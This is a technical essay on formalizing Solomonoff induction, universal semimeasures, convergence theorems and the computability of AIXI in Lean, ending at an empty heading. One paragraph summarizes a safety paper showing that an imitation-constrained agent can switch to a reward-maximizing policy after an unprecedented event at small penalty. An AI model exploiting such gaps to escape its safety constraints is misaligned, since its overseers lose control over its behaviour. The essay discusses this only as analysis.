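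It also follows that no program can list the computable measures in a uniform way. Given such a list, a program could compute its mixture to any accuracy, since the terms it leaves out contribute at most their total weight, and the mixture would be a computable measure dominating all the others. The list of semimeasures contains every computable measure, but no program can pick the measures out. Every measure on the list is computable, because the values for all strings of length n must total exactly 1, so once the lower bounds total 0.99, each bound is within 0.01 of the true value.

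Published proofs on this topic have also needed repairs. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* shows that no semimeasure that a program can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all computable measures. It reports minor errors in Li and Vitányi's textbook proof of a weaker result, and finds that another proof in the same book works only for an infinite alphabet.

### Mixtures and universal machines

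Solomonoff's prior M, defined by a universal monotone machine U, agrees with ξ up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that, apart from the value at the empty string, the priors defined by universal monotone machines are exactly the universal mixtures.

The step from machine to mixture is short. Every program on which U prints anything consists of a code I(i) for a machine T_i followed by an input for T_i. Sorting the programs by their first part gives

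M(x) = Σ 2^(−|I(i)|) λ_i(x), over all i,

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i, reading coin flips, prints something beginning with x. No code is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1.

The other direction requires a machine whose codes have the right weights. If T_0 should have weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, it gets one code of 1 bit and one of 3 bits. If the weight is only lower semicomputable and its estimate later rises by 1/16, T_0 gets another code of 4 bits. The Kraft–Chaitin theorem guarantees that suitable codes remain available, whatever order the requests arrive in, as long as the total weight is at most 1.

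Both directions rely on a lemma that is harder to formalize than the mixture, which requires only arithmetic and one computable function. The lemma states that every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν comes from some monotone machine. Gács again refers to a standard construction, which reserves for each string x a set of input sequences with total probability ν(x), inside the set reserved for x without its last bit. When the bound for x0 rises by 1/8, the machine must find another 1/8 of the inputs that it has reserved for x but not yet given to x0 or x1. These inputs are guaranteed to be available only if each stage satisfies the semimeasure inequalities, so the raising step is necessary here too. A formal proof would have to track these sets as they grow, show that a machine reading its input bit by bit never has to retract output, and show that the probabilities converge to ν.

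The machines also need a definition. Turing machines are easy to list, since every table of instructions defines one, but proving anything about simulating them is laborious. A machine could instead be defined as a computably listed set of pairs (q, y), each meaning that the machine has printed at least y after reading q. The pairs must be consistent: if one input begins with another, one of the two outputs must begin with the other. To list all consistent sets, a second repair drops each pair that conflicts with an earlier one. This would prove that a program can list the machines, which Li and Vitányi leave unproved.

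Authors also mean different things by "universal". Wood and colleagues require U to simulate every machine after reading a code for it. Gács calls a machine optimal if its output probabilities are a universal semimeasure, which is a weaker condition. To show that it is weaker, Wood and colleagues change any dominant semimeasure δ so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each, and halve δ on all longer strings. The new function is still dominant, with constants half as large. But no universal machine in their sense produces it, because such a machine sometimes simulates one that never prints anything, so there is some probability that no first bit appears. Young adds a still weaker notion, a machine that can print every string. A machine that copies its input can do this, but it prints n zeros with probability only 2^(−n), so it doesn't dominate the machine that always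 prints zeros. A formal definition that requires only dominance is enough for the prediction theorems, but under it the exact equivalence with mixtures is false.

Even with the right notion of universality, the equation M = ξ can't be proved in Lean. M(ε) is 1, but ξ(ε) is always less than 1 because some semimeasures in the sum assign ε a value below 1.

### Choices in a proof assistant

Starting from the mixture avoids machines with tapes but still requires a formal notion of program. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes the one in Lean's Mathlib. Programs are codes for partial recursive functions, which act on the natural numbers and may be undefined for some inputs. One universal function runs any code on any input. Lean automatically finds how to encode other data types, such as pairs and lists, as natural numbers. Mathlib also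 has a version of the universal function that bounds the computation and so always returns an answer, which the stages f_t require.

Proving that a program can compute g_t will probably take the most work. Mathematicians usually justify such a claim just by describing the procedure. In Lean, someone has to build the whole function, including the recursion over strings and the arithmetic with fractions, from pieces already proved computable in Mathlib. Rounding every value at stage t down to a multiple of 2^(−t) would simplify the arithmetic, since each value would then be a natural number over a known denominator. The rounded values would still never decrease as t grows, and they would have the same limit.

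A more dangerous choice is whether to require uniformity in the index. Wood and colleagues define a universal mixture over "an enumeration" of the lower semicomputable semimeasures and conclude that the mixture is lower semicomputable. This conclusion is false if an enumeration can be any function from the natural numbers onto the class, because reordering the list produces uncountably many different mixtures and there are only countably many programs to approximate them. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) avoids the problem by accepting only lists that come from a listing of all monotone machines. In Lean, the hypothesis must be that one program approximates ν_i(x) given both i and x. The weaker hypothesis that for each i some program approximates ν_i looks almost the same but is not enough.

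The sum should also run over indices, not semimeasures. Many programs approximate the same semimeasure, so the list contains repetitions. This is harmless because a semimeasure that occurs several times receives the sum of the weights of its indices.

A formalization could represent the values as rational numbers, real numbers or nonnegative reals extended by infinity. Programs can handle the rational approximations but not their limits. The extended reals suit the limits because every infinite sum of nonnegative terms exists there, so no proof has to establish convergence first. A formalization would probably use rationals for the approximations and extended reals for the limits, and prove once that the supremum of the approximations is the value. Gács instead defines ν as lower semicomputable if a program can list all pairs (x, r) with r a rational number below ν(x), and rightly calls the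 equivalence with rising approximations easy to show, though a formalization in Lean would still have to include the proof.

Dominance is easy to misstate. The constant must be positive, and it may depend on ν but not on x. If the quantifiers are in the wrong order, each string gets its own constant, and the statement is true of any function that is positive everywhere. If the constant can be 0, the statement is trivially true.

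Discrete and continuous semimeasures need separate definitions, even though the literature often uses one word for both. A universal continuous semimeasure M gives every string of zeros at least some fixed positive value, because "always 0" is one of its hypotheses and all these strings are beginnings of the same sequence. A universal discrete semimeasure m must divide a total weight of at most 1 among these strings, so its values tend to 0 as they get longer. Gács shows that, for a string x of length n, −log m(x) exceeds −log M(x) by at most about K(n) and is never smaller by more than a constant. Ciletti (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Approximations of Lower Semi-Computable Semi-Measures*, describes this split between finite and infinite sequences as a problem for the whole field, since basic notions such as complexity and randomness are defined on spaces that don't match. Until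 someone unifies the two, a library needs discrete semimeasures for K and continuous ones for prediction.

### Weights and constants

Leike's weights 2^(−K(ν)) make the definition depend on the theory of prefix complexity. Proving that ξ is lower semicomputable then requires a program that approximates K from above, and proving that the weights add up to at most 1 requires Kraft's inequality. With the weights 2^(−(p+1)), a geometric series is enough, but the dominance constant is poor. Program number 1,000,000 gets a weight of about 2^(−1,000,001), so ξ may need about a million bits more than μ_p to encode a string. The weights 1/((p+1)(p+2)) are just as easy to compute and add up to exactly 1. They give the same program a weight of about a trillionth, which lowers the possible excess to about 40 bits. These weights seem the best compromise for a first formal proof of dominance.

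Some later theorems need more than dominance. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pursues reward but is penalized for departing from a Bayesian imitation of trusted humans. The imitation is a universal mixture of hypotheses about what the humans would do. Each hypothesis ν has a variant ν′ that agrees with ν until some unprecedented event and from then on follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. Until the event happens, the two fit the data equally well. The program for ν′ is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ depends on the complexity of the event and the reward function but not on ν. The variants therefore keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the mixture's weight, and the agent can switch to the reward-seeking policy for a penalty of at most about Δ bits.

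This proof compares the weights of two related programs, so it depends on weights that fall with program length. If program number p has weight 2^(−(p+1)), the ratio of the weight of ν′ to that of ν has no positive lower bound, because adding a few bits to a program typically multiplies its number. A library meant for such results should therefore prove dominance for arbitrary lower semicomputable weights and treat 2^(−K) as a special case.

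The constants also depend on the machine. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states dominance as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x), where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting code for a machine that computes ρ. The inequality holds as written if the codes are those that U reads. If K is defined by another universal machine, it needs an extra factor that depends on the two machines but not on ρ or x. Textbooks usually fix one machine at the start and then stop mentioning it. In Lean it is safer to make the machine an explicit argument of both M and K, so that nobody can combine theorems about different machines without supplying the factor.

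### What the Lean library contains

Milovanov's library already covers a good part of this. Besides the lemmas about mixtures and dominance, its June description, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists semimeasures defined by machines, separate modules for universal semimeasures, and a Kraft–Chaitin-style coding construction. The step from mixtures to machines requires that construction. Many of the results use the extended nonnegative reals and hold up to a constant factor. This part of the library was developed from prefix machines, so it seems to concern mainly discrete semimeasures.

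The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, includes monotone complexity and Solomonoff induction, which belong to the continuous theory. Neither description mentions the exact equivalence between mixtures and universal machines. This omission matters little for formalizing prediction or AIXI, because dominance is enough for the main convergence theorem and the mixture provides it directly.

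AIXI does need a list of environments, but the repair works for them with one change. An environment gives each history h a weight ν(h), the probability of its percepts given its actions. For each next action a, the weights of the histories that extend h by a and one percept must total at most ν(h). The raising step therefore computes this total for each action and, if the largest total exceeds the current bound for h, raises the bound to that total. With finitely many actions and percepts, the rest of the proof works as before.

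## Proving that the predictions converge

If the measure that generates the data is in the mixture, ξ dominates it, and so ξ's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff published this result in 1978, and Milovanov (2020) proves it in one paragraph in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*. A formal proof has to be longer, mainly because ξ is not a probability measure.

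### Solomonoff's bound

Let μ be a computable measure with weight w in the mixture, so that ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every string x. Then

ln( μ(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w) whenever μ(x) > 0.

This already limits how badly ξ can do on any single sequence. Sterkenburg defines a predictor's loss on each bit as −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to that bit, so its total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string. If w = 2^(−10), ξ's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than 10, however long the string is.

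To get from charges to prediction errors, take all strings of length n and average the logarithm, counting each string in proportion to its probability under μ. The result is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_n = Σ μ(x) ln( μ(x)/ξ(x) ), over all x of length n.

Since no logarithm in the average exceeds ln(1/w), D_n doesn't either.

The next step splits D_n by time. Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products of conditional probabilities, one for each bit of x, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over the bits. After some given beginning, let p be the probability under μ that the next bit is 1, and q the probability under ξ. On average, this bit contributes

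d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

which is the relative entropy between two predictions of a single bit. The chain rule says that D_n is the sum of the expected values of d at steps 1 to n.

Pinsker's inequality then turns entropy into squared error: d ≥ 2(p − q)². The bound ln(1/w) doesn't depend on n, so it also covers infinitely many steps. Writing p_t and q_t for the two predictions of bit t, and E for the expectation under μ, we get

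Σ E[ (p_t − q_t)² ] ≤ ½ ln(1/w), over all t.

For w = 2^(−10), the right-hand side is about 3.47. Each step at which ξ's prediction is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, so the expected number of such steps in an infinite sequence is at most about 347. For errors of 0.5 or more, it is at most 14. Halving w raises the bound of 347 by about 35.

The error bound depends heavily on the choice of weights. If program number 1,000,000 computes μ, the theorem bounds the total expected squared error by about 14 with weights 1/((p+1)(p+2)), but by about 347,000 with weights that halve from each program to the next.

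Leike also counts wrong guesses, where a predictor guesses whichever bit it assigns the higher probability. Suppose μ gives all its probability to one sequence. Whenever ξ guesses wrong, it has given the true bit a conditional probability of at most 1/2, so its value for the string falls by at least half. That value can't fall below 2^(−10), so ξ makes at most 10 wrong guesses. If μ is instead a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6, the best guess is always 1. ξ guesses 0 only when its prediction is off by at least 0.1, and each such guess raises the chance of an error from 0.4 to 0.6. Over an infinite run, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most about 69.

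These results don't let us predict when the bad predictions will occur. For example, a sequence of 10^100 zeros followed by ones has a short program, but ξ may well give the first 1 a low probability. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability Solomonoff's prior gives the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

### Convergence with probability 1

Let S be the total squared error along one infinite sequence drawn from μ. Its expected value is at most ½ ln(1/w). If S were infinite with positive probability, its expected value would be infinite too. So S is finite almost surely, meaning with μ-probability 1. Whenever S is finite, its terms tend to 0, so ξ's prediction approaches μ's almost surely. The proof exchanges an infinite sum with an expectation, which is valid because the terms are nonnegative, and it needs no further probability theory.

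Convergence here means that the difference between the predicted and true probabilities tends to 0, though their ratio may still grow. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives the example of a source whose n-th bit is 1 with probability 1/(2n³). With probability 0.45, it prints only 0s. Along that sequence, Solomonoff's probability for a 1 also tends to 0, but it is at least a constant times 1/n², so it exceeds the true probability by a factor that grows without limit. The ratio tends to 1 almost surely only for the symbols that occur.

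### What the short proof leaves out

The formula for d used 1 − q as ξ's probability of a 0, but that probability is smaller than 1 − q whenever ξ loses weight. Pinsker's inequality still gives the bound, because the smaller denominator makes the true contribution larger than d. Milovanov assigns all the missing weight to the bit 0, which turns ξ into a measure that predicts 1s exactly as before and still dominates μ. For errors in predicting 0s, the missing weight has to go to the bit 1, so the two cases are separate theorems.

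The chain rule for D_n also needs an extra initial term, ln(1/ξ(ε)), because ξ(ε) is less than 1. The term is positive, so a paper proof can ignore it, but a Lean version of the equation without it would be false.

Strings of probability zero cause a different problem, because the conditional probability of the next bit is 0/0 when μ(x) = 0. Hutter and Muchnik sum only over strings with positive probability. Lean's convention that 0/0 = 0 does no harm here, because the whole term is multiplied by μ(x). The logarithm is a bigger problem. In Lean, a real number divided by 0 is 0, and so is the logarithm of 0. If one predictor is certain of a 1 and another is certain of a 0, a literal copy of the formula gives them a relative entropy of 0 instead of infinity. Pinsker's inequality for this pair would then be 0 ≥ 2, which is false. The lemma must either assume that ξ gives positive probability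 to everything that has positive probability under μ, which dominance guarantees, or allow relative entropy to be infinite.

Solomonoff's normalization divides ν(x0) and ν(x1) by their sum to turn a semimeasure ν into a measure. Leike says that the result is a measure by definition, but the division is undefined when the sum is zero. For example, a machine that prints a single 0 and then stalls forever gives both 00 and 01 the value 0. For ξ the sum is always positive because ξ dominates the fair coin, and a formal proof would have to include this step.

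Normalizing also changes the predictor. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's theorem may not apply to such a sequence, because perhaps no computable measure in the mixture fits the whole sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed as an open question whether Solomonoff's method learns to predict predictable bits like these. Tor Lattimore and colleagues found in 2011, as Leike reports, that the normalized version always does, but the unnormalized version can fail.

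Hutter and Muchnik's own proof of convergence avoids most of these problems. In place of relative entropy it uses the Hellinger distance,

h = Σ ( √ξ(a|x) − √μ(a|x) )², over all symbols a,

and shows directly for a semimeasure that the expected sum of h over all steps is at most ln(1/w). It works for any finite alphabet and has no logarithms of zero in it. It also shows that the sum is unlikely to exceed ln(1/w) by much: the probability of an excess of c or more is at most e^(−c/2). Applied to ξ with its missing weight assigned to one bit, this puts the probability of 1,693 or more steps with an error of at least 0.1 below 0.7% in the example. The bound of 347 on the expected number gives only about 20%. For a library, this looks like the better lemma to prove first. It should cover any measure μ and any semimeasure that dominates it, since computability matters only for getting μ into the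 mixture.

### Merging of opinions

A predictor's probabilities for the next bit can converge to the true ones while its beliefs about the whole future remain wrong. Let μ be a fair coin, and let ρ give a 1 at step t with probability 1/2 + 1/(4t^(1/4)). The two predictions differ by 1/8 at step 16 and by 1/40 at step 10,000, and the difference tends to 0. But they disagree about whether, from some step on, the 1s so far will always outnumber the 0s. Under ρ this has probability 1, because the surplus of 1s grows like n^(3/4) and chance fluctuations grow hardly faster than √n. Under μ it has probability 0, because the lead keeps changing. Conditioning on any finite amount of data leaves both probabilities unchanged.

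David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions in 1962. It assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under the learner's measure. Under this condition, the largest disagreement between the two measures about any event, given the data so far, tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite future. Leike applies the theorem to the claim that all ravens are black. If the claim is true with probability 1 under μ, the learner's probability for it tends to 1, even though the learner has only ever seen finitely many ravens.

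Dominance implies absolute continuity, so Solomonoff's predictor should merge with every computable measure. Leike states this as a corollary of a theorem about two probability measures, but Solomonoff's prior isn't a probability measure. He mentions that a semimeasure corresponds to a probability measure on the set of finite and infinite sequences. One way to use this is to add a third symbol meaning "the sequence has ended", which repeats forever once it occurs. The missing weight of ξ goes to sequences with this symbol, μ gives them probability 0, and the theorem applies. A formal proof must also extend the inequality ξ ≥ wμ from strings to arbitrary events. The result also implies that ξ's probability that the data will ever stop tends to 0, which is slightly stronger than the same claim about the next step alone.

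The prior can predict well at most steps without merging with the true measure. Suppose the data come from a coin with an uncomputable bias r. Leike explains that the prior still predicts well except in a vanishing fraction of steps, since it contains coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to r, but that it doesn't merge with the true measure. His argument needs a correction because, for some r, the prior gives positive weight to the set of sequences in which the proportion of 1s tends to r, although he says the weight is 0. Some uncomputable numbers are limits of a computable sequence of fractions r_1, r_2, .... If r is one of them, a program can toss a coin with bias r_t at step t, and the proportion of 1s then tends to r almost surely. His conclusion still holds if the set also requires the proportion to approach r at a fixed speed, because a program that produced such sequences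 with positive probability would make r computable.

Sterkenburg derives convergence of the next-bit predictions from the merging theorem, which is quicker on paper. In Lean, the entropy or Hellinger proof is almost certainly less work, and unlike merging it gives numerical error bounds. Merging becomes worth the effort for agents, because their estimates of the value of their own policies depend on the long-run future.

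The usual proof of merging tracks the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as data arrive. Under ξ, extended by the third symbol, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. It converges to the density of μ with respect to ξ, and dominance ensures that it is at most 1/w. If the two measures still disagreed substantially about some future event, later data would have to change the ratio again.

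Mathlib has the main tools for this, including martingale convergence and densities. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes around 10,000 lines of code about kernels, which assign a probability distribution to each point of a space and so can represent one-step predictions. The code includes a theorem for splitting a joint distribution into conditional ones. Mathlib also has the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which builds a distribution over infinite sequences from one-step predictions. In October 2025, Mathlib defined relative entropy, but Degenne and a colleague had moved over only a few of its properties from a separate project. Solomonoff's bound can be proved before the rest are moved, because each D_n is a finite sum.

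In *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, Freer (2026) wrote over 42,000 lines in three months, with heavy use of AI models, to prove a classical theorem about sequences whose order carries no information. He proved it in three separate ways, one of which uses martingales that run backward in time. A single proof of merging should therefore be a good deal shorter.

### Sequences on which convergence fails

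Solomonoff's theorem allows exceptions with total probability 0. Ideally, the exceptions would all be sequences that don't look like draws from μ. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "looks like a draw from μ" precise. A sequence is random for μ in this sense if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c μ(x) for each of its beginnings x, where M is Solomonoff's prior. Such a sequence obeys the law of large numbers and passes every other test of randomness that a program can carry out. The random sequences together have μ-probability 1.

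Since Martin-Löf randomness can be defined using M itself, it seemed natural that M's predictions would converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Li and Vitányi published a proof in their textbook. Hutter and Muchnik report that both this proof and one in a later paper were wrong, and they show that the claim is false for some universal semimeasures.

Milovanov gives a short version of the counterexample. It treats an infinite bit sequence as a binary number between 0 and 1, and uses a random number α that a program can approximate from below. One such number is Chaitin's, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. The fair-coin measure restricted to numbers below α is a semimeasure, ν. It is lower semicomputable because the region below the approximations only grows as they rise. If α begins with 0110, a 1 after 011 would lead to numbers above α, so ν predicts a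 0 with certainty. Given the bits before it, ν also predicts each of the other 0s in α with certainty, although a fair coin gives each 0 probability 1/2.

ν isn't universal on its own, but it becomes universal when mixed with a little of M. For a similar α of their own, Hutter and Muchnik calculate that a mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of all steps. Since α is random for the fair coin, the predictions should have tended to 1/2. Hutter and Muchnik's second proof works with an arbitrarily small admixture. It shows that either M or the altered mixture fails, but doesn't determine which.

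Convergence for almost every sequence doesn't imply convergence for every Martin-Löf random sequence, because Martin-Löf randomness excludes only those sets of probability 0 that a program can cover by ever smaller collections of strings. Milovanov points out that the set of exceptions in Solomonoff's theorem may not be of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter showed that convergence also fails on some random sequences for a wide class of universal semimeasures. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors there are sequences on which their predictions don't converge to each other. In Lean, "for almost every sequence" and "for every random sequence" are different statements, so Lean won't accept a proof of the first as a proof of the second.

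Hutter and Muchnik also found a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose predictions converge on every random sequence. It mixes only measures and functions that behave almost like measures up to some length and are 0 on longer strings. However, it no longer dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

### A checked predictor and a wrong lemma

Milovanov proposed another remedy, based on the idea of minimum description length: use the single hypothesis that gives the shortest account of the data. After seeing x, his predictor picks the computable measure Q with the smallest value of

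3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x)

and predicts the next bit as Q does. One K(Q) is the cost of describing Q, and −log₂ Q(x) is roughly the number of bits needed to encode x with Q's help. The other 2K(Q) is an extra penalty for complexity. If "fair coin" has complexity 5 and "always 0" has complexity 10, then after n zeros their scores are 15 + n and 30, so "always 0" takes over after the fifteenth zero.

This predictor converges to the true measure P on every sequence that is random for P. Very complex measures can't match P's score, which leaves finitely many candidates. Those for which the sequence isn't random fall steadily further behind. If the sequence is random for a candidate Q as well as for P, then the predictions of Q and P approach each other, by a theorem of Vladimir Vovk. The total squared error is finite on each random sequence, and so is its expected value. However, the proven bound is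 much worse than Solomonoff's. It grows like K(P) · 2^(1.5K(P)), while Solomonoff's grows like K(P). For K(P) = 10, the extra factor is already about 33,000.

*Prediction and MDL for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2024) adds a section with better bounds for the case where P belongs to a known class of measures. A program must be able to list the class, and the class must contain the average of any finite number of its members. The proof uses a lemma about randomness deficiency, which is essentially log₂(M(x)/P(x)) and measures how implausible x is as a draw from P. If a string has deficiency D, every longer string that begins with it has deficiency at least D − 2 log D, up to a constant, so later data can't make the string look much more plausible under P.

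This is true for a fixed P, because the constant may depend on P. But the proof applies the lemma to many competing measures at once and needs one constant for all of them, and no such constant exists. Suppose P gives the first bit probability 2^(−20) of being 0, and after a 0 predicts a particular incompressible string of 100 bits with certainty. After the initial 0, the deficiency is about 20. After the next 100 bits, M has fallen to 2^(−100) or less while P is still at 2^(−20), so the deficiency is −80 or lower. Under the lemma, it would have stayed at about 11 or more. A longer string makes the gap arbitrarily large.

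Milovanov's Lean library contains a formal counterexample to this uniform version of the lemma. According to *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, it also contains corrected bounds for such classes, and these bounds are still polynomial in the complexity of P. The main theorems never used the lemma. Lean has now checked the convergence on random sequences and both finiteness results. The description also lists the prediction of selected bits, but it doesn't specify which form of Solomonoff's bound the library proves.

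## Stating how uncomputable the objects are

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior M or AIXI's policy, but some functions are more uncomputable than others. A program can at least approximate M from below. The usual scale for such differences is the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies sets by the quantifiers in their definitions.

### Counting quantifiers

"Program e halts" means that there exists a number k such that e halts within k steps. A program can check whether e halts within k steps, so the set of halting programs is in the class Σ₁. "Program e halts on every input" means that for all inputs i there exists a k such that e halts on i within k steps. This definition needs two quantifiers, and the set of programs that satisfy it is in Π₂. In general, Σₙ and Πₙ definitions have n alternating quantifiers followed by a condition that a program can check. A Σₙ definition starts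 with "there exists" and a Πₙ definition with "for all". A set that has both a Σₙ and a Πₙ definition is in Δₙ, and Δ₁ contains exactly the sets that a program can decide.

Δ₂ contains exactly the limit computable sets. A set is limit computable if a program can guess at every stage whether x is in the set, changing its guess only finitely often and ending on the right answer. Then x is in the set exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ₂ definition. Equivalently, after every stage there is another where the guess is "yes", which is a Π₂ definition.

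Conversely, every Δ₂ set has a Σ₂ definition, under which x is in the set if some number a satisfies a checkable condition R(x, a, b) for all b. Negating the set's Π₂ definition gives a similar condition S for x being outside the set. At stage t, a program tries a = 0, 1, …, t in order and guesses according to the first condition that holds for every b up to t. Every wrong candidate eventually fails and a right one never does, so the guesses settle on the correct answer.

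This equivalence is Shoenfield's limit lemma. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) states it along with Post's theorem, which implies that a program with an oracle for the halting problem could decide exactly these sets.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a simple example of a limit computation, which guesses that a program never halts and changes the guess if the program does halt. The guess changes at most once, but no program can always name a stage after which the guess is final, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For sets in Δ₃, the approximation needs a limit inside another limit.

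### The levels of M and AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, require an ideal agent to be at least limit computable, since no ordinary program can approximate anything higher up. They find these levels:

| Object | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | not computable |
| Conditional M | limit computable (Δ₂) | neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
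| Normalized M | limit computable (Δ₂) | neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| Measure mixture | Π₂ | not limit computable for some universal machine |
| AIXI | Δ₃ | not computable for any universal machine; Σ₁-hard for some |
| ε-optimal AIXI | limit computable (Δ₂) | Σ₁-hard for some universal machine and some ε |

A function is upper semicomputable if a program can approximate it from above. A policy is Σ₁-hard if a program with access to it could answer every halting question. A policy is ε-optimal if its value after every history is within ε of the best possible.

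The measure mixture is M without the programs that print only finitely many symbols. The statement that a program prints forever has the form "for all n there exists a k", which explains the higher level. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) expect the lower bound to hold for every universal machine but leave this open.

### Dividing two lower bounds

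Predicting the next bit requires the quotient M(x0)/M(x), but a program can compute only rising lower bounds for the two numbers. Suppose the bounds are 0.2 for M(x0) and 0.4 for M(x), so the estimated quotient is 0.5. If the bound for M(x) rises to 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.4. If the bound for M(x0) then rises to 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.6. The estimates converge to the quotient because M(x) is positive, but none is guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on it.

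No program can approximate M's conditional probabilities from below, by an argument that Leike and Hutter credit to Sterkenburg. Suppose one could. Then another program could build a sequence by adding 0s until it has confirmed that M gives the next 0 a probability above 1/2, and then adding a 1. It always gets this confirmation eventually, because M's probability for another 0 approaches 1 as the 0s continue. Repeating the procedure produces a computable sequence in which M gives the next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge on every computable sequence. Conditional M isn't upper semicomputable either. Given the empty string, it equals M itself, which is lower semicomputable, so approximating it from above as well would make M computable, which it isn't.

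This affects how a library should define environments. The mixture of all environments is itself an environment if the definition requires the probability of a whole sequence of percepts to be lower semicomputable, but not if it places that requirement on the probability of the next percept. The second definition fits Mathlib's tools for one-step predictions better, so someone working in Lean might well choose it by accident.

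### Ties between actions

AIXI's optimal value is also a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities, and therefore limit computable. To act, AIXI must compare the values of its actions. For limit computable numbers, "greater than" is a Σ₂ condition and "at least as great as" is a Π₂ condition. A policy with a fixed rule for ties uses both conditions, so it is in Δ₃.

An optimal policy can fail to be limit computable because of ties between actions. Leike and Hutter construct an environment whose observations first give the number of a program n. The agent then chooses between action β, which gives reward 1 forever, and action α. If the agent chooses α, the environment runs program n on a hidden input i, which has probability 2^(−(i+1)). The environment then gives reward 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise never responds. So α is as good as β only if program n halts on every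 input. An optimal agent that prefers α in ties therefore chooses α exactly when program n halts on every input, and no limit computation can decide whether it does.

Allowing a small error removes this difficulty. If program n halts on every input except 9, α is worth only 1/1024 less than β. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can ignore all inputs from 7 upward, since their total probability is 1/128. For each of the other seven inputs, the agent can assume that program n runs forever until it sees the program halt, so it corrects itself at most seven times. In general, a program can keep its current action until it estimates that another is better by more than a fixed margin. Once its estimates are close enough to the true values, it stops switching. Without the margin, it could switch forever between two equally good actions.

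The published proof has a gap here, because it allows the same error at every step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and values range from 0 to 1. Taking an action with reward 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the value by only 0.005. An agent that accepts losses of up to 0.01 could do this at every step and lose half of the total value. The theorem still holds if the tolerance starts at ε/4 and halves at each step, since the losses then sum to at most ε/2.

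The proof about ties concerns a specially built environment. In AIXI's own mixture, other environments can change which of α and β has the higher value. According to the paper's abstract, AIXI is not limit computable, but the proof of this for AIXI itself uses a specially chosen mixture and an older definition of value that counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had already shown that a newer, recursive definition lowers the upper bound for AIXI from Δ₄ to Δ₃. The table uses the newer definition, and its lower bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable.

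AIXI is not computable under either definition. If a program computed its policy, another program could run an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. In it, AIXI never deviates and gets no reward, so its estimate of its future reward tends to 0, the true value. But the value of deviating is at least w under the mixture, so AIXI would eventually deviate, which is a contradiction.

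Allowing an error doesn't make AIXI computable either. For ε = 1/9, Leike and Hutter choose a mixture in which, after certain histories, the better of two actions depends on whether a given program halts. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so every ε-optimal policy solves the halting problem. However, a program can compute an ε-optimal policy if the agent knows the true environment, that environment is a computable measure, and the discount function is computable.

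### Which real-valued functions count as computable

The hierarchy classifies sets, but M and the value function return real numbers. Leike and Hutter therefore call a function f limit computable if the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q, for rational numbers q, is in Δ₂. They define the other levels the same way. This definition is stricter than approximation by a program, though they treat the two as equivalent.

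For example, let f(e) be 2^(−k) if program e halts after exactly k steps, and 0 if it never halts. A program can compute f(e) to any accuracy by running e for long enough. But deciding whether f(e) > 0 means solving the halting problem, so f isn't computable under their definition.

This breaks their lemma that sums and differences stay on the same level. The functions f + √2 and √2 are both computable under the strict definition, because their values are irrational and a good enough approximation settles any comparison with a fraction, but their difference is f, which is not. The same counterexample works for Δ₂ if the programs have a halting oracle. Leike and Hutter's two formulas for conditional M have a related flaw, since they can disagree when the probability is exactly q.

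According to a footnote in the paper, the results in the table hold under a slightly different definition as well as the strict one. In Lean, it is better to call f limit computable if some program outputs fractions that converge to f(x). Mathlib's theorems on limits of sums, products and quotients then replace most of the lemma.

### Relative computability in proof assistants

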